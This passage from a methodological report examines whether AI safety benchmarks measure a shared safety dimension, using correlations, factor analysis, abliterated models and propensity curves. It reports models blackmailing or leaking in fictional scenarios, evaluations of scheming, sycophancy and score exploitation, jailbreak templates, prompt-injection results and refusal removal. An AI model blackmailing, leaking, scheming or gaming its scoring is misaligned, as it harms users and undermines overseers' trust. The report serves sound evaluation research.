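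The data provide some evidence against a strong general dimension. With 18 independent models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm runs from about −0.45 to 0.48. If both tests had loadings of 0.8 on a safety factor, they would correlate at 0.64, which is outside the interval, but loadings of 0.6 would give a correlation of 0.36, which is inside it. So the two tests probably don't share a strong safety dimension, but they could share a moderate one.

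For comparison, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors using 134 models and eight benchmarks. Wang and colleagues say their study needs a larger sample of models run as agents. They later expanded their sample to 41 models, but only for tests that don't involve tools.

### Comparing the scores with other behavior

Instead of looking for a factor, an analyst can ask whether a score is related to some other behavior that matters. Wang and colleagues used three outside measures:

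- τ²-bench measured success at ordinary tasks, using 40 multi-turn tasks from a retail setting.
- A set of fictional scenarios measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking information, over 100 decisions.
- StrongREJECT measured jailbreak resistance, using 50 forbidden requests in three published templates designed to get past a model's safeguards.

The table's first column of numbers gives plain rank correlations with the knowledge score. The other columns give partial correlations, which remove the part of each score that the knowledge score predicts.

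| Outside measure | Knowledge score | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is the only clear link between a safety benchmark and an outside measure. The sample was 19 models from eight developers, and the 95% interval was 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled whole developers. The link doesn't seem to be due only to failed attempts being scored as safe, because the correlation was still 0.67 when the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini.

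Two models with jailbreak results had no AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tested how every combination of scores for the two would affect the correlation. It stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but its interval would have included zero if both models had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm.

Both tests measure whether models comply with harmful requests, so they should rank models similarly. The result suggests that AgentHarm's ranking isn't specific to its own tasks and scoring program. It doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general, and the correlation between AgentHarm scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

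After adjusting for knowledge, the researchers detected no link between task success and any of the three safety scores. With this sample size, they could reliably detect only partial correlations stronger than about 0.62. The interval for AgentHarm's partial correlation with task success ran from −0.79 to 0.23, so models that complete fewer harmful tasks could be noticeably worse at ordinary ones.

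Whether R-Judge scores correlate positively with avoiding blackmail and leaks depends on the metric. Across the 18 models the evaluations share, the correlation was 0.41 with specificity and −0.46 with recall, though neither was statistically significant. One would expect opposite signs if avoiding blackmail and leaks were related to how readily a model calls records unsafe, rather than to how well it tells unsafe records from benign ones.

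### Capability and blackmail in a larger sample

The correlation of −0.44 in the table means models with more knowledge blackmailed or leaked more often. Wang and colleagues tested this again after adding 19 mostly newer models.

| Model sample | Models | Correlation of knowledge with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | −0.44 |
| Added | 19 | 0.07 |
| Combined | 40 | −0.16 |

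The relationship looks weaker in the larger sample, but the interval for the change (−0.25 to 0.78) includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

The correlation also varied widely between developers. It was 0.71 among Anthropic's five models and 0.59 among OpenAI's eight, but −0.90 among Qwen's five and −1.00 among Mistral's four. These groups are too small for the individual figures to be reliable. However, models with similar knowledge scores also behaved very differently. DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaks in 19% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and o3-mini in 99%. This is plausibly because developers train their models differently, though the knowledge score may also miss relevant abilities.

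### Four benchmarks on newer models

Li and colleagues compared 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints under pressure to reach a performance target. The table shows four of the models. Higher scores mean less safe behavior.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
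| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues measured agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 if they are unrelated. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). No pair of benchmarks had a statistically significant correlation after correction for multiple comparisons. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated and that the benchmarks may measure independent dimensions of safety.

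InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to W, which mostly reflects the other three benchmarks. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, and only one of 50 attacks succeeded against the other, Grok 4.20.

The AgentDojo scores may also be reversed. If they are correct, every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's task, and agents often fail even at ordinary tasks. In Inspect Evals' tests, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks without an attack. *ToolHazard* used other attacks and reports success rates above 30% for three of them against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the model is vulnerable but can resist some attacks.

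An ambiguous label could have caused a reversal. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. The Inspect Evals documentation describes security as avoiding the attacker's goal, but calls it the attack success rate in brackets. If the software's "security" score is actually the attack success rate, subtracting it from one gives the share of attacks that failed.

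Li and colleagues attribute the scores of 1.00 to capable agents that follow every instruction, including injected ones. They point out that models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's five task suites. But the rankings would also be similar if the scores were reversed, because the reversal would affect every suite. Checking the raw logs for a few sessions would show whether the scores are reversed.

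The measured agreement between the benchmarks depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo column. Recalculated from the rounded scores, with tied models sharing a rank, W is 0.19 with the column as published and 0.56 with it reversed. Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Until someone checks the column's direction, the study is weak evidence that agent-safety benchmarks disagree.

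### A weak pattern across OpenAI's models

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found some shared structure in a broader set of tests. They compared OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on behaviors such as scheming, flattering the user and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

The rank correlation between pairs of evaluations averaged 0.107, compared with −0.019 to 0.029 in shuffled data. The first principal component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. Both values are higher than chance would produce, but the correlation is weak. If a single factor with equal loadings produced an average correlation of 0.107, it would account for only about 11% of the variance in each evaluation. The correlations were stronger within some groups of evaluations than others, which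 suggests several smaller dimensions.

All the models came from one developer, so the correlations could simply reflect separate improvements in training that its newer models share.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran an experiment that addresses this problem more directly. They trained two models with the same amount of computing, but replaced 5% of one model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including AgentHarm, and its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

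This is better evidence of a shared tendency than the correlations, because the researchers changed only a small part of the training and many behaviors changed together. It still doesn't show that released models differ mainly in that tendency. Developers change many parts of training at once, and some of those changes may improve one behavior while making another worse.

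## Checking whether a dimension predicts anything beyond its own tests

A factor can fit the scores well and reappear in new samples of models without being a property of those models. A good fit means only that the scores correlate as they would if such a property existed.

### Causes and summaries

Stewart and colleagues use the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this realist reading, refusal strictness is something in the models that makes them refuse and so affects their benchmark scores. Alternatively, strictness may only summarise the scores, as a grade average summarises a student's marks. Such a summary can be useful, but it can't explain the scores.

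Principal components are calculated to summarise a set of scores. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) criticises personality researchers for describing five principal components of questionnaire scores as biologically based tendencies. When some of those researchers tested the same structure with confirmatory factor analysis, they blamed its poor fit on the method.

Factor models treat the latent variable as the source of the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that using such a model makes sense only if the variable is real. They accept that a good fit doesn't prove this, because many different processes could have produced the same data. Hood, however, argued in a 2013 reply that researchers can choose such a model without believing that the construct exists (cited in Peterson, *Methodological empiricism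 and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*).

Even if a factor is real, according to Borsboom and colleagues, it can explain why some people score higher than others without matching any process inside one person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it is a cause within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits him with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

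With people, it is almost impossible to test whether a dimension found across a group also describes each individual, because testers would have to ask someone the same question many times and erase their memory in between. Testers can do this with an AI model, since each new conversation starts from the same weights. They can also alter the model and test it again, so they can investigate part of this philosophical dispute by experiment.

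### How small abilities can produce a general factor

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear in test scores even when no general ability exists. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) dates his insight to 1914, ten years after Spearman's paper.

In Thomson's account, the mind has a great many small, unrelated abilities, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a random share of them, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities the test draws on. Two tests correlate because some abilities contribute to both. If the tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂, the expected correlation is

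r = √p₁ × √p₂

This has the same form as the product of two loadings in a one-factor model. Three tests that draw on 81%, 64% and 36% of the abilities will have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. A single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 reproduces those correlations exactly, and the same holds for any number of tests. The loadings then measure how many abilities each test draws on.

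A model might have separate habits of responding cautiously to drug names, signs that a user is a child, fictional framing, and so on. If every refusal test drew on many of these habits, the tests would share a strong factor even though the model had no single tendency to refuse.

*Measuring mental capacity* describes Thomson's bonds account and Spearman's general factor as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. But Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that the bonds account only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and points out that Thomson never claimed to describe how the mind physically works.

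Whether refusal is one underlying tendency or many separate habits matters to a developer trying to change the model, though it may not matter to a buyer who wants to predict the model's score on another refusal test. If refusal consists of many habits, training a model to see through fictional framing should improve its scores only on tests that use such framing. If there is one underlying tendency and the training strengthens it, scores should rise on all the refusal tests, roughly in proportion to each test's loading.

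### Same trait, different method

A factor may also come from the way the tests are scored. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than tests of different traits by the same method.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes convergent evidence, which shows that scores relate as expected to measures of similar constructs, from discriminant evidence, which shows that they relate as expected to measures of distinct ones. A scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes both as criteria. For example, a test of strategic deception should distinguish it from sycophancy.

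The invented correlations below come from tests that fail the check. Each score is the sum of 0.5 times a trait, 0.7 times a method effect, and a unique part. The traits and methods are all unrelated to one another.

| | Refusal, judge | Truthful, judge | Refusal, multiple choice | Truthful, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, judge | 1 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Truthful, judge | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
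| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Truthful, multiple choice | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1 |

The two refusal tests correlate at only 0.25, while the two judge-scored tests correlate at 0.49. An analyst who had used the same judge for every test would never see the 0.25. If that analyst added judge-scored tests of privacy and bias, all six correlations between the four tests would be 0.49, and one factor with loadings of 0.70 would fit perfectly. That factor would consist entirely of the judge's habits, such as a preference for cautious wording, but the analyst could easily name it "general safety".

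Leaving out developers or collecting new models wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same judge would score every sample. The analyst needs a second method. If each test had a trait weight of 0.8 and a method weight of 0.4, the tests would pass, because the two refusal tests would correlate at 0.64 and the two judge-scored tests at only 0.16.

Few safety studies have a full table of this kind. Desai and colleagues found an effect of scoring format, which is a bad sign, and string matching may explain the contextual harm factor. The link between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is more encouraging because those tests use different tasks.

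### Models with refusal removed

Another check is to compare models already known to differ on the trait. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, May 2026) did this with Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. It compared each model with an "abliterated" version, made by suppressing the direction in the model's internal activity that drives refusal. The two versions are the same size and should be about equally capable, but their safety scores should differ.

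Gautam and colleagues examined several tools, including Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for finding worrying behavior. In Petri, one language model, the auditor, talks with the model being tested, and another grades the transcript on 38 dimensions. They used eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios and ran each combination of models ten times.

They then checked which of the 38 dimensions shifted between models in two contrasts. The safety contrast compared the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model with its abliterated version, and the size contrast compared the ordinary models with 4 and 35 billion parameters. They generally counted a shift only if it was at least half a point on a scale from 1 to 10.

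| Result | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never appeared in a transcript | 13 |
| Appeared in under 5% of transcripts | 8 |
| Appeared more often but responded to neither contrast | 3 |
| Responded to safety only | 4 |
| Responded to size only | 4 |
| Responded to both | 6 |

Fourteen dimensions were active. Four of them responded only to model size, including scenario realism, which sounds like a property of the test. Cooperation with human misuse was among those that responded only to safety. The 24 inactive dimensions may still be useful in other scenarios, since Petri was designed to discover problems rather than produce a fixed score.

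A dimension can have consistent scores and still fail to separate models that are known to differ. Scores for unprompted bizarre behavior depended heavily on which model was tested and almost not at all on which auditor or judge was used. By that standard, the dimension is a good measure of something about the models, but it didn't reliably separate the ordinary models from the abliterated ones. AUROC is the chance that a random run from one group scores higher than a random run from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values for this dimension were 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three model sizes. For the "concerning" dimension, they were at least 0.99 with every reliable combination of auditor and judge.

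For the dimension called "admirable", the judge accounted for at least as much of the variation in scores as the tested model did, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A factor with a high loading on this dimension could therefore easily reflect differences between judges rather than between the tested models.

In a principal component analysis of the 14 active dimensions, the first component explained 52.7% of the variance, and four components together explained 80%. This is weak evidence of a general safety tendency. If the analysis pooled ordinary and abliterated models, abliteration itself could have created the first component. Suppose the ten dimensions that responded to safety were unrelated within each group, but the groups' averages differed by three standard deviations on all ten. If the groups were the same size and the other four dimensions were unrelated to these ten and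 to each other, the first component would explain 52% of the variance. One judge also scored all 14 dimensions from the same transcripts, so there is no second method to compare the results with.

Comparing models before and after refusal is removed can show whether a score detects refusal, but not whether it detects other traits, such as dishonesty. Removing refusal is also an extreme change, so a score that detects it may still fail to rank two released models correctly. The tested models, auditor and judge in the Petri analysis all came from the Qwen3.5 family, and a judge from another family might give different results.

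Even so, the method would be a good test of the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. If the factors are named correctly, abliterated models should score much lower on refusal strictness and about the same on truthfulness. If over-refusal is the other end of the same axis, they should also refuse fewer harmless requests. In the Petri analysis, the over-refusal dimension fell only slightly, but the scenarios may not have given models many chances to over-refuse.

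### When the best value is in the middle

In the 2PL model, a higher θ always means a better chance of passing an item with positive discrimination. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that this suits capabilities but not propensities, their term for what a model tends to do, because too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

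They therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(pass) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The constant A makes the probability exactly 1 halfway between the limits, and the slope a is steeper for narrower intervals. The table uses limits of −1 and 1 and a slope of 2.72, which their formula gives for this interval if the basic slope is 1. The 2PL column uses the same slope but only the lower limit.

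| θ | 2PL | Two-sided curve |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.07 |

Ordinary factor analysis would also miss this relationship. Across five models with these values of θ, the correlation between θ and the two-sided pass rate is zero, even though θ completely determines the pass rate.

The objection is weaker for refusal than it looks. More readiness to refuse is always better on a clearly harmful request and always worse on a clearly harmless one. Each item therefore has a one-sided curve, and the harmless items have negative discriminations on the refusal axis. The best position is in the middle only because a good model has to pass both kinds of item. An analyst can therefore keep the 2PL but shouldn't describe a higher θ as "safer". The two-sided curve is necessary when a model at either extreme would fail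 the same item, such as a question about medicine doses where a good reply gives some information with a warning.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set each item's limits using a written rubric, so a model's θ depends on GPT-4.1's ratings but not on which other models were in the study. They tested twelve models for preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge, but not for refusal. When system prompts told the models to be more or less biased on these four propensities, the measured θ usually changed accordingly, with correlations of 0.9 or more in most cases.

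They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model gets right on six existing benchmarks. For benchmarks left out of the training data, adding propensity ratings to capability ratings raised the average AUROC by 0.019, with increases for ten of the twelve models. When the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero. As they describe the experiment, the added ratings described the questions, so it doesn't directly test whether a model's own θ predicts its behavior.

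A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026), made the method available for many more traits by releasing rubrics and 8,376 items for 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism. Some items penalize too much of a trait and others too little, but no item has limits on both sides. A second language model recovered both intended limits exactly for 30.5% of the items, and to within one level for 83.2%. The release includes no estimates of any AI system's propensities, so the battery still needs testing against behavior.

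Models that recognise a test may also behave differently outside it, a problem that Gautam and colleagues leave open for their own scoring tool.

### What to report

Readers can judge a derived dimension only if they can see the choices behind it.

| Part of the report | What readers need |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, developers, base models and test dates, and which models the analyst dropped |
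| Orientation | What earns a higher score on each test, and which scores the analyst reversed |
| Number of dimensions | Every criterion tried, including any that disagreed |
| Loadings | The full table with uncertainty ranges, the rotation, and the correlations between factors |
| Deletion tests | Results without each developer, model family and benchmark |
| Outside predictions | Links to behavior measured with different prompts and scoring, and results for known groups |

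A report should describe the scoring process in the same detail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends recording the exact system prompts, judge versions and scoring rubrics, and stating whose values decide what counts as harm. Only 34% of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed documented their blind spots. Gautam and colleagues would also list claims that the results don't support, such as legal compliance or safety in general.

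The report should normally give a profile of each model's position on every dimension. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models on overall safety, but it can't show that one model is safer than another on any particular attribute. If a buyer needs a single total, the report should explain how the analyst chose the weights.

One possible basis is how often each kind of request occurs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* multiplies the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 0.05% and 5.93% of conversations. That works out at about one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 conversations and 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its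 own formula.)

Weights based only on frequency would make self-harm count for almost nothing in the total, even though a single failure there could lead to someone's death. The analyst therefore has to weigh severity too, but only 14 of the 210 benchmarks include a principled justification for how they grade it.
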